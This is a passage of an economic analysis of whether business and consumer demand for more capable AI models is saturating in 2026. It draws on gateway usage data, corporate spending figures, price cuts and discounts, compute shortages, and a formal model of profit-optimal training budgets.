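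Spending has the opposite bias, because people also pay for things other than capability. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, so closed models cost nearly eight times as much. The price gap in the table is about the same size. Customers may therefore be paying more for closed models partly to get privacy, support or a familiar brand. They may also be paying for abilities that benchmarks miss, which would count as capability. The comparison is loose, since one figure uses 2025 list prices and the other uses what customers paid in 2026, but it is a good reason not to treat three-quarters of spending as three-quarters of the demand for intelligence.

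The shift toward open models challenges the no-plateau view, whether measured by spending or tokens. On Vercel's gateway, open models' share of spending more than tripled between June and August, and heise online (2026) reported that their share of tokens had passed 70% by October. But the open models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2025, and OpenRouter says they spread because they became good enough for agents to use. Someone who moves from last year's frontier model to this year's cheap one may be getting a more capable model.

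In Vercel's April 2026 data, coding agents accounted for 22% of spending and 20% of tokens, while personal assistants accounted for 20% of spending and 40% of tokens. Coding customers therefore paid about twice as much per token as personal assistant customers. Vercel attributes differences in spending to how much harm a mistake would do. Yet back-office agents, which Vercel counts as a high-stakes use, accounted for only 6% of spending and 15% of tokens, the lowest price per token of any use it lists.

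One possible explanation is that a single job contains both easy and hard steps. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index June 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of spending at 70–80% in each high-stakes use, including back-office work. A company might have a cheap model read thousands of invoices and pay Anthropic to deal with the few that look wrong. Its demand would then be saturated for reading invoices but not for dealing with the problem ones, and no figure for back-office work as a whole could show that difference.

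### The overshoot index

The Christensen Institute's overshoot index is meant to detect saturation from which models buyers choose. It tracks the tokens that OpenRouter's customers send to each model every day, which came to more than 190 trillion a week by late October 2026. Chris Selland, who compiles the index, had earlier sorted about six weeks of these tokens by the list price of the model that handled them (*Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, 2026). About 80% went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more.

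Those figures may understate the use of expensive models. When Selland sorted the same tokens by output price, only 57% were below $1 and 10.5% were above $5. Output often makes up much of the bill, especially for models that reason at length, so the second set of figures is at least as informative.

Selland then describes several mistakes that anyone using such data could make. In one example, a company cut a model's price from $5 to $2 in August, which moved 1.64 trillion tokens a week out of the price band of $5 or more. The band's volume therefore seemed to have fallen by a third while the whole market grew by two-thirds, which looked like a clear case of overshoot. Counting that model at its old price, the band's volume rose 2%.

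Several other expensive models seemed to have lost all their customers because they had dropped out of the top 50, below which OpenRouter doesn't publish separate figures. Newer models had replaced them with almost the same volume. Selland also found that a model's recorded price could change when customers' requests moved to a different host, even though nobody had changed what they charged.

After these corrections, cheap models had gained share mainly from the middle of the price range. The volume going to the most expensive models stayed roughly flat, but their share fell because the rest of the market grew so fast. Selland concludes that it is still unclear whether frontier models exceed what buyers need, because usage data show the capability buyers choose, not what their work requires. A company may buy the best model because nobody will be blamed for choosing it. Selland proposes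 publishing a standard for success, then running real business tasks on every model from the cheapest up. This would show what the tasks require by the researchers' standard, but a buyer's standard might be higher.

### What routing shows about hard requests

Companies already run a version of this test when they route each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it well enough. A router estimates the request's difficulty and picks a model before any model has answered. In a common variant, called a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the request to a stronger one if the answer looks unreliable.

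Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give a formula for the savings when there are two models:

R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

Here ρ is the cost of a request on the strong model divided by its cost on the cheap one, and φ is the share of requests that go to the strong model. R is the cost of using the strong model for everything divided by the cost of routing. If the strong model costs 25 times as much and gets 5% of requests, routing cuts the bill by a factor of about 11.

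Applying the formula in reverse gives a rough estimate of how many requests need a strong model. Elbakoury and colleagues report that published routing systems range from halving the cost to matching a frontier model's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. If the strong model had cost 25 times as much as the cheap one in every case, it would have received between about 17% and 48% of requests. The true shares depend on the prices and tasks in each test, but these results suggest that cheap models can handle at least half of many workloads.

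This claim is about the number of requests, but hard requests are often longer. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, only 2% of requests go to the strong model, but each uses a hundred times as many tokens as the others. That 2% accounts for about two-thirds of all tokens and 98% of spending, and routing cuts the bill by less than a third. This customer would seem almost entirely saturated by request count, even though it would be one of the strong model's best customers.

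The results also depend on how many extra errors the buyer will accept. Some systems aim for 95% of the frontier model's score. If that model is right 99% of the time, the target allows the error rate to rise from 1% to almost 6%. The errors can also be concentrated among a few people. A cheap model could be right on 99% of questions overall and still fail every question about one kind of drug interaction, and a router that measured only average accuracy would still select it.

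A router must also identify which requests are hard. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the strong one is right 99% of the time, and the buyer wants 98%. If hard requests look just like easy ones, the router has to send 89% of all requests to the strong model. The savings almost disappear, so the buyer would sensibly pay for the strong model on nearly every request, even though the cheap one could have handled most of them. This is probably common in medicine and law, where the person asking may not think to mention the detail that makes a question difficult.

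### Who is in the sample, and how easily they switch

OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers, many of them at young companies. Demirer and colleagues say that OpenRouter's figures shouldn't stand for the whole market, which is much larger. Microsoft's Azure service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly what OpenRouter handled in the entire year. Demirer and colleagues found that Azure customers' use wasn't concentrated on frontier models either. But Azure offered only a limited range of models, and most of the popular ones were from OpenAI, so its customers' choices are weaker evidence of what they wanted.

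Gateways probably attract people who like to compare prices, because easy switching is a large part of what they offer. A bank that has decided to buy everything from Anthropic has less reason to use one. If so, gateway data understate demand for the strongest models. But the gateways' focus on developers tends to make the data overstate it, since programming is the task for which buyers seem most willing to pay.

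Customers might also stay with an older model out of habit, or because switching would mean retesting their software. On Azure, more than half of companies used only one model in a given month. Most of those that used several still gave more than 90% of their work to one, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly trying the others out. A company that uses one model for everything may have chosen it for its hardest task or its most common one, so its use of that model for translation is weak evidence of what it would pay for a better translator.

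Aubakirova and colleagues make a stronger claim about lock-in. They argue that the first model to solve a customer's problem keeps that customer, who has built software around it, and they call this the "glass slipper" effect. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, a much higher proportion than among those who started later. But this measure counts anyone who comes back at all, including someone who has moved nearly all their work elsewhere, and even in these groups most people had left within five months.

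Other evidence suggests that gateway customers switch models quickly. All ten of the most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 were less than ten months old. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November 2026, models in Vercel's data had a half-life of six weeks, and most traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume customers use more than 30 models on average. So habit probably can't explain why these customers send so few tokens to the strongest models, though it may matter much more at large companies that don't use gateways.

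Customers who switch quickly to a better model may not be willing to pay more for it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models barely changed. Much the same happened with Claude 4 Sonnet, which cost about the same as its predecessor. These customers evidently wanted the improvement, but they didn't have to pay extra for it. Adner and Levinthal's satisfied consumers would behave the same way. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model well short of the frontier, seemed to add new use without taking much from existing models.

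### Chat subscribers

Demirer and colleagues exclude people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT directly, although many of the everyday tasks in premise 1 happen in those chatbots. Role-play is the closest thing to consumer demand in the gateway data, and its buyers moved to cheaper models. But role-play is entertainment, and someone who is happy with a weaker model for a fantasy story may want a much better one for a question about their pension.

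The number of people on each subscription plan would not settle whether consumer demand for stronger models is saturated, because more expensive plans also include more usage. Subscribers also pay nothing extra to use a stronger model within their allowance, so they may choose it even if they would not pay for the improvement. A chatbot company could test this by offering some of its $20 subscribers the same allowance on last year's model for $12. If most accepted and were still content with the older model after several months, that would be better evidence of saturation among consumers than anything in the gateway data.

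## What prices and discounts reveal about willingness to pay

Sellers changed their prices so often in 2026 that the changes serve as rough experiments in how buyers respond. Most prices fell, which can happen for several reasons, so some observers were wrong to infer from this alone that buyers no longer cared about better models.

### Why a price can fall while willingness to pay does not

Suppose the accounting firm would pay up to $250 a month for a strong model to check its tax filings. If only one company sells such a model, it might charge $200. If a second company offers an equally good one, and each costs $20 a month to run, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $20. If running costs then fall to $5, the price will probably follow. The firm would still pay $250 if it had to, so the price is only a lower limit on what buyers would have paid.

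The effective price is the average that buyers pay per million tokens across the models they choose. It can fall even if no seller changes a list price, because customers may move to cheaper models or use the same model differently. Willison (2026) gives an example of the second in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On the first day, Willison's coding agents used about 59 million tokens for $83, or $1.41 per million, because nearly all of those tokens were repeated input, billed at a discount. A 300-word question with a 600-word answer would have cost about $37 per million tokens. So the average price falls as agents spread, regardless of how much buyers value the model.

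Tokens are also an unreliable unit for comparing prices, because models use different numbers of them for the same work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices, but Willison reports that Artificial Analysis spent $13,129 to run its benchmarks on Fable and $5,324 on Astra. A seller can also charge more for the same text without changing the list price. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same standard price per token as its predecessor, but it split an English document into about 40% more tokens.

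### List prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of a fixed level of AI capability fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, then the company's cheapest current model, matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. Prices can fall this steeply without any change in what buyers want, because developers keep finding cheaper ways to build and run models.

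Prices for the newest and best models have gone both ways. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line by 67% with Opus 4.5 in late 2025, according to the research firm YipitData. In April 2026 OpenAI doubled the price of its flagship with GPT-5.5, which cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Fable 5 was more expensive still, and by October OpenAI had matched its price with GPT-6 Astra. In November both companies charged 20% less for the successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's range changed like this:

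| Date in 2026 | Top model (input / output) | Cheapest model (input / output) | Ratio of input prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol ($5 / $30) | GPT-5.6 Luna ($1 / $6) | 5 |
| End of July | GPT-5.6 Sol ($5 / $30) | GPT-5.6 Luna ($0.20 / $1.20) | 25 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra ($10 / $50) | GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 / $0.50) | 100 |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 / $40) | GPT-6 Luna ($0.10 / $0.50) | 80 |

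Anthropic's price range has widened too. Its newer small model, Haiku 5.5, costs a tenth as much as Haiku 4.5 for all but long prompts, and an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2. Anthropic would have little reason to offer one model at eighty times the price of another if it thought its customers had enough capability for every task. But list prices show only what sellers ask for, and perhaps very few customers pay the highest ones.

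OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to cheaper production. It said engineering work by Sol had reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments had made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. If those gains combine, they lower costs by about 30%. Yet OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and the mid-range Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI may have found larger savings on Luna that it didn't disclose, but competition probably explains much of the difference, since Luna competes most directly with cheap open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that customers lately seemed much more interested in price.

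OpenAI's descriptions of its models also suggest where it expects customers to pay more for capability. It advertises GPT-6.2 Astra "for your hardest projects" and GPT-6.2 Sol, at a quarter of the price, "for everyday work". In June it used almost the same words as it now uses for Sol to describe GPT-5.6 Terra, which cost $2.50 and $15. Sol costs $2 and $10. Buyers of the everyday model have therefore been getting newer models for slightly less money, much as Adner and Levinthal would expect of satisfied consumers. OpenAI can see what its customers do, so its division of the market deserves some weight. However, Astra might cost four times as much only because it is four times as expensive to run.

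### What businesses paid

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, tracks what its customers spend on AI. Its economists' September letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), contains some of the best-known evidence for a plateau. The effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents. Frontier models' share of tokens had dropped from 53% in August to 45%. Among the 1% of firms that spend most on AI, the median firm spent $7,205 per employee in August, nearly 10% less than in July. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default because they were good enough.

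The move away from frontier models explains little of the fall in price. In Ramp's later figures, frontier models take about 70% of spending, which suggests their tokens cost nearly three times as much as other tokens. At that ratio, a drop from 53% to 45% of tokens lowers the average price by about 7%. Even if the other models had been free, the average would have fallen by only 15%. Frontier models also had a larger share in September than at the start of July. Most of the 41% fall must therefore have come from other causes, such as price cuts, repeated input and switches between models within the same group.

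The drop in spending by the top 1% is even weaker evidence. Ramp first put July's figure at about $7,400, then raised it to about $8,000 as late transactions arrived. August's figure hadn't had time for a similar revision. If it later rose by as much, the decline would shrink to less than 3%. Ramp also pointed out that many engineers take August off.

By October these firms were spending much more, a median of $10,200 per employee, up 9% in a month (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, even as the average price of a token fell another 21%. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, remains worried because total spending rose only 1.65% and the top 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Much of the recent growth came from customer service, which rose from 0.8% of classified spending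 in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks that work suits cheaper models.

*The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the same data had shown total spending roughly flat in August and September while token use kept rising. That could mean businesses had little use for extra capability, but fixed budgets would produce the same pattern. Uber, for example, limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool. If prices halve, an engineer at the limit can use twice as many tokens, and Uber still pays $1,500. Spending will stay flat until Uber changes the limit, even if the engineer wants a better model.

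Other sellers saw faster growth. Spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37% in July while the average price fell 13.6%, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Those figures imply that token use grew by nearly 60%, though some of that growth may have come from customers who moved to Vercel from elsewhere.

Ramp's figures on Fable 5 are closer to a direct test of willingness to pay for capability, because Fable was both the best model on sale and the most expensive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in its first month, Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp took this as a sign that Fable's price had reached the limit of what businesses would pay for AI.

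The figures limit only the extra amount that most businesses would pay for Fable over models such as Sol. Suppose a coding job costs $10 on Sol and $20 on Fable, and a firm thinks Fable's result is worth $8 more. The firm will choose Sol, but it is still willing to pay $8 for the added capability and would choose Fable at $17. Kharazian made much the same point in September, telling Roytburg (2026), for *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that "prices are relative to the other products available on the market" and that the mid-tier ones were also very good.

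The weak uptake of Fable counts against the idea that programmers always want the best model. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who thought Fable was incredible. But because Fable was so expensive and Opus was adequate for most code, Breunig says, "we started to think about what work went where." Programming is the task gateway customers seemed most willing to pay for, yet Breunig's demand for a better model looks saturated for much of it.

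### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In late July 2026, OpenAI began selling Luna and Terra through OpenRouter at half price. Three days later it cut their list prices, and the half-price offer applied to the new prices. The input prices below are calculated from OpenAI's price lists and the discounts in OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*.

| Dates | Luna, per million input tokens | Terra, per million input tokens |
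|---|---|---|
| July 9–26 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| July 27–29 | $0.50 | $1.25 |
| July 30–August 14 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| From August 15 | $0.20 | $2.00 |

Compared with the 19 days before the offer, average daily use of Luna rose 13.8 times and use of Terra 5.6 times. For changes this large, the price elasticity is the power that links the change in price to the change in quantity:

elasticity = ln(growth in tokens) / ln(old price / new price)

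At 90% off, Luna's price fell by a factor of 10, so its elasticity was ln(13.8)/ln(10), or about 1.1. At 60% off, Terra's fell by a factor of 2.5, so its elasticity was ln(5.6)/ln(2.5), or about 1.9. Customers spent about 1.4 times as much on Luna as before (13.8 × 0.1) and 2.2 times as much on Terra (5.6 × 0.4).

These results appear to support the Jevons paradox, the idea that making a resource cheaper to use can increase its total consumption. Investors often cite it when AI prices fall, because they hope extra use will more than make up for the lower price. But applying the discount results to the whole market raises several problems.

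The discounts changed partway through the 19 days. Luna was half price for the first three days, then fell to 10% of its original price. If customers used it equally every day, they paid an average of about 16% of the original price, not 10%. The elasticity would then be about 1.4, and spending would have grown to 2.3 times its earlier level. Use probably grew after the second cut, so the true figures should lie between the two sets of estimates. For Terra the correction is small.

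About three-quarters of the gain also came at the expense of competitors. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose 7.1 percentage points, from 0.7% to 7.8%, while rival developers lost 5.3 points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. These elasticities, like Demirer and colleagues' estimate from competing hosts, partly measure how easily customers switch sellers. If every developer had cut its prices by 90%, none could have gained customers this way, and total use would have risen much less.

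A loss of share doesn't prove that rivals lost any work, though. OpenRouter says that use of other companies' models rose gently during the offer. But OpenRouter's paid traffic was growing by about a quarter every 19 days, on average, in 2026, so rivals would probably have grown faster without the discounts. That means the extra Luna and Terra tokens probably weren't all new demand.

Some of the new use may have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere. The half-price offer applied on OpenRouter, so a company buying Luna directly from OpenAI could save money by switching. OpenRouter would record the switch as growth even if the company used Luna no more than before. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), so it wouldn't take many such companies to change its totals.

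The models were also new. OpenAI had released all three GPT-5.6 models on July 9, so the comparison period covers their first weeks on sale, when many developers were still testing them. To check whether the launch explains the increase, OpenRouter uses Sol, which stayed at full price. Sol's use rose only 11%, which suggests the launch wasn't the main cause. But Sol isn't a perfect comparison, because developers may try a flagship immediately and take longer to move routine work to a cheap model.

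The totals proved unstable when the discount ended. The prices of Luna and Terra doubled on August 15, yet over the next six days customers used 38% more of them per day than during the discount. An ordinary demand curve can't explain that increase. In posts on August 28, OpenRouter said it was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only about a third of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the discounted models used them in those six days. A few large customers could therefore also have produced much of the original jump.

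The most useful result for premise 1 may be that Sol's use didn't fall when its price rose relative to Luna's. Sol cost five times as much as Luna before the discounts and fifty times as much from July 30, which gave customers who thought Luna good enough for their work a strong reason to switch. When OpenAI halved Sol's price on August 17, its use jumped immediately. So some customers seem to have valued Sol's extra capability a great deal, and others wanted it but not at full price. However, three weeks isn't long for a company to test a cheaper model and switch, and some of the customers who arrived for the Sol discount probably came from rivals too.

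### Could a shortage look like saturation?

Under the no-plateau view, a good explanation for the move to cheaper models is that developers don't have enough computing capacity to sell everyone the best ones. Suppose a developer's customers use 100 billion tokens a day of its best model and 100 billion of its small one. A year later they want 1,000 billion of each at the same prices, but the developer can serve only 340 billion from the best model. It raises the price or limits use, and customers move the other 660 billion to the small model. The best model's share of tokens falls from 50% to 17%, which looks like saturation even though demand for it has grown tenfold.

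Those growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a given size was growing 3.4-fold a year and token use about tenfold. Epoch expected the price of the most capable models to rise for people willing to pay, while everyday users moved to smaller ones. According to Epoch, these users wouldn't necessarily lose anything, since small models soon catch up with today's frontier.

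There were signs of a shortage in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had been growing at an annual rate of 80-fold when the company had planned for tenfold. Customers had frequent outages and ran into usage limits, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. In April the software platform GitHub paused new individual subscriptions to its coding assistant and restricted Claude Opus 4.7 to a $39 plan, because agents were using so much computing power. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions over similar concerns, but repeatedly postponed the removal and dropped the plan in July. Prices were also consistent with a shortage. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were both expensive by the standards of the time, and the average price per token on Vercel's gateway rose almost 20% in May.

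A shortage could also have reduced Fable's sales directly. Subscribers could spend only half of their usage allowance on it, and for weeks they didn't know how long that access would last. A business might have hesitated to build its software around Fable as a result. Ramp's figures for that first month may therefore understate how much businesses would have bought if Anthropic could have supplied it without limits.

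But Epoch's growth rates are less persuasive than they look. The tenfold figure measures tokens that companies served, so they must have had the computing capacity to serve them. Use can outgrow the capacity to run large models only if customers move to smaller ones, developers run models more efficiently, or idle chips come into use. All three could happen even if everyone got the model they wanted. Epoch acknowledges that its measures of demand are imperfect and that it doesn't know how large the models behind them were. Its estimates for the end of 2025 are also very wide. The chips it studied could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, while demand was between 200 million and 4 billion.

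By late summer, a shortage explained prices less well. OpenAI temporarily lifted one of its usage limits in July and offered its flagship, Sol, at half price in August. A company has little reason to offer such a discount if it is already selling all the flagship use it can supply. OpenAI then priced September's GPT-6 Sol at half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made their top models cheaper in November. More efficient models could have eased the shortage, or it might have been mainly at Anthropic. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's effective price was nearly double OpenAI's for most of the year, though customers may also have paid more because they preferred its models.

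Cheap models can also take a larger share without demand for frontier models falling. Goldman Sachs found that total token use grew about 18-fold between December 2025 and late September 2026, while demand for frontier models grew half as fast, according to 许 in *AI交易裂缝扩大*. Depending on how Goldman defined "half as fast", frontier use grew between four- and tenfold. Some of that growth must reflect lower prices and better models, but it would be unlikely if customers had lost interest in frontier models.

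Developers could use data they already have to tell a shortage from saturated demand. They know how often customers reach their usage limits on each model, how many requests they turn away, and how many chips sit idle. In a shortage, customers would keep reaching the limits on the strongest model, and their work would quickly fill a new data center even at the same price. If demand were saturated, most customers would stay well within their limits, and the new chips would be partly idle until the developer cut its prices or found other uses for them.

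A shortage should also raise the profit margin on the strongest model, because customers bid against one another for it, whereas saturation should push its price down toward the cost of running it. But strong competition lowers margins too, so low margins alone wouldn't show that demand was saturated. A developer could run a better test by doubling some subscribers' allowance for the strongest model without changing the price or telling them which tasks to use it for. If they moved their drafting and summarising to it, the limits had been holding back at least some everyday demand, though not necessarily demand that anyone would pay for. The developer could then charge for the larger allowance and see who kept it.

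## Whether a plateau in demand would slow the training of stronger models

If such tests showed that most buyers already had all the capability they would pay for, developers might reasonably cut back on training, because a better model would no longer earn back its cost. This is the reasoning behind the slowdown view, which *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) turns into an economic model. We can use that model to work out how flat demand would have to be before more training became unprofitable.

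### Buyers with thresholds

In the model, each buyer requires a minimum quality. They pay nothing for an AI model below that threshold and nothing extra for one far above it. The company that would stop checking invoices once accuracy passed 99.5% is one such buyer. Every buyer is therefore eventually saturated, and demand grows only when a better AI model meets the higher thresholds of other buyers.

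The price a developer can charge per token is:

p = ω f(q) − δt, where f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

Here q is quality and t is the number of tokens sold. The constant ω sets how much buyers in general will pay for quality, and δ sets how far the price must fall to sell another token. The important number is γ, which describes how quickly the number of buyers falls as thresholds rise.

When γ is above zero, willingness to pay has a ceiling, because too few buyers have high thresholds for f(q) to exceed 1/γ. When γ is zero, f(q) is the natural logarithm of q, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount. Near −1, willingness to pay is almost proportional to quality, and each doubling adds nearly twice as much as the one before. Hao and Merrill assume γ is no lower than −1, because economists usually expect returns to diminish.

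| Quality (q) | f(q) if γ = 1 | f(q) if γ = 0 | f(q) if γ = −0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 2.08 | 5.14 |

Quality is expensive. It depends on n, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a language model), and on d, the number of tokens in the training data:

q = min(an^α, bd^β)

Whichever is scarcer, parameters or data, limits quality, so the developer has to increase both together. The constants a and b measure how efficiently a training method uses parameters and data. Both α and β are roughly 0.3, so doubling quality takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, and therefore about a hundred times as much computation. Training costs 6nd/E dollars and running the model for customers costs 2nt/E, where E is hardware efficiency, the number of calculations a dollar buys. The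 developer chooses the n, d and t that bring the most profit.

We can infer little about γ from Premise 1. The premise means that models have passed buyers' thresholds for everyday tasks, but γ depends on how many buyers are still waiting for something better. The slowdown view holds only if few buyers are still waiting.

### How much training would pay

Hao and Merrill don't derive an exact formula for the best training budget, but they do derive an upper limit on how fast it can grow as hardware improves. The limit is proportional to:

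E^((1 − αγ) / (1 + αγ))

With α = 0.3 and γ = 1, the exponent is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, so a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency allows training spending to rise by a factor of up to 10^0.54, or about 3.5. The limit is a factor of 10 at γ = 0 and 40 at γ = −0.77.

These limits are loose, and Hao and Merrill think they could be tightened. We can get a closer estimate by finding the model size n at which one more parameter would add as much to costs as to revenue. With γ = 1, the added revenue is proportional to n^(−1.3) and the added training cost to n/E. Setting the two equal makes n^2.3 proportional to E. Training spending is proportional to n²/E, and therefore to E^(−0.13). After a tenfold hardware gain, the developer would use about 7.4 times as much computation for training but spend about a quarter less on it.

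| γ | Upper limit on training spending after a tenfold hardware gain | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 times | 0.74 times |
| 0 | 10 times | Barely changes |
| −0.77 | 40 times | 2 times |
| −1 | 72 times | 2.7 times |

The closer estimates, which apply when E is already large and nothing else changes, make the slowdown view look stronger than the upper limits do. If willingness to pay has a ceiling, cheaper computing gives a profit-seeking developer no reason to spend more on training, just as someone with a more fuel-efficient car may drive further and still spend less on petrol.

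Hao and Merrill compare their limits with the actual growth in developers' spending. They assume that hardware efficiency grows 1.37-fold a year and the efficiency of training methods threefold. Spending could then grow at most 4.11-fold a year at γ = 0 and 7.59-fold at γ = −1. They take actual growth to be fivefold, which would be rational only if γ were about −0.77 or lower.

However, the fivefold figure measures computation, while the limits are in dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also reports fivefold annual growth in training computation, but only 3.5-fold growth in the cost of training. Raffel gives fivefold as Epoch's figure for cost, apparently from the same confusion. Growth of 3.5-fold is within the limit for γ = 0, so this comparison doesn't show that developers are overspending, but the limit is too loose to show that their spending is rational. On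 the closer estimate, spending at γ = 0 should be almost flat even with better training methods, and it grows 3.5-fold a year only if γ is about −0.8. Hao and Merrill's −0.77 is close to this value only because their growth figure is too high and their limit is too loose, and the two errors happen to offset each other.

The model also allows for a slowdown unrelated to demand. If developers run out of training data, a larger model brings no benefit, so the best training budget falls in proportion as hardware gets cheaper. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the budget to a tenth, however strong demand was. Falling training budgets therefore wouldn't by themselves prove that demand was saturated.

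### Reading demand from developers' budgets

A value of γ inferred from developers' spending is weak evidence about what buyers want. Hao and Merrill arrived at −0.77 by working out what demand would have to be for that spending to make sense, so citing the number as evidence that the spending makes sense would be circular.

Growth in the number of buyers could explain the spending just as well. The model holds that number fixed, but if the number of buyers doubled and the new ones had the same mix of thresholds as the old, the best training budget would roughly double too. A customer base growing 3.5-fold a year would justify the present growth in spending even at γ = 0. Such growth is plausible, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Once most people who could use AI are using it, developers will depend much more on those whose thresholds no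 model has reached. Until then, a low willingness to pay for quality might not show up in developers' training budgets.

A better way to estimate γ would be to count the tasks that customers first give to AI when a stronger model comes out. If each equal improvement in quality led to fewer new tasks than the last, after adjusting for growth in the number of customers, γ would probably be above zero.

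The model also treats quality as a single number, and its single γ averages over tasks with very different demand. A developer that sees no money in better summaries can train its next model mainly on something else, such as long coding jobs. Its training budget might then keep growing even though the average buyer is satisfied.

### Reasons to keep training anyway

Hao and Merrill assume a single seller that cares only about profit. Real developers have rivals, and competition can make training a stronger model worthwhile even when buyers won't pay more for it.

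Suppose two developers share a saturated market, and each earns $5 billion a year before training costs. A better model costs $2 billion to train. Buyers won't pay extra for it, but most will choose it if the price is the same, so a developer that trains it alone will earn $8 billion before training costs and leave its rival with $2 billion. Each developer does better by training, whatever the other does. If both train, they split the market as before, and each is left with $3 billion instead of $5 billion. A single seller would keep the old model, because training a better one would add to its costs without raising its revenue.

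This fits the gateway data, in which customers moved to new models within weeks when the price was about the same. It also fits how observers describe the industry. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Axios wrote in June that Anthropic was ahead but that its lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, expected Anthropic to use its profit margins to fund new models that would extend the lead.

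But rivalry can't keep developers paying rising costs for long in a market that isn't growing. If the next model costs 3.5 times as much, or $7 billion, even a developer that trains it alone is left with $1 billion, compared with $5 billion if neither trains. In this example, rivalry delays the slowdown by one generation of models, after which training continues at the same pace only if someone else covers the losses.

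Investors might keep funding the training of stronger models through a plateau in demand if they expect much more capable systems later. OpenAI already spends far more than its customers pay it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked figures for 2025 that put OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion, its costs at $34 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, nearly four times its 2025 revenue.

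Investors' patience still depends partly on sales. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had benefited from looking more disciplined. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, rated Anthropic's revenue highly, in part because it estimated that existing customers were increasing their spending by at least 40% a year. A plateau would weaken that kind of forecast. Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, argues that developers will soon need investments large even relative to the GDP of major countries, and will have to justify them by showing real effects from widespread use.

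Governments might also fund stronger models, since an army might want the best model even if office workers don't. Leicht doubts that secret cyberwarfare programs or military coordination projects would be enough to sustain the investment. Anthropic's operating expenses are running at about $70 billion a year, so a government contract worth $5 billion a year would cover only 7% of them. A government that feared losing a race might pay far more, but Leicht argues that it would also want to use the models throughout its forces, which would leave less computing capacity for developing new ones.

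A developer may also want a stronger model for its own researchers. According to R&D World, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. A model that made this work 20% more productive would be worth nearly $4 billion a year to the company, even if no customer wanted it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its planned share sale, concludes that Anthropic's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. But better research brings in no money for chips until the company sells a product that results from it.

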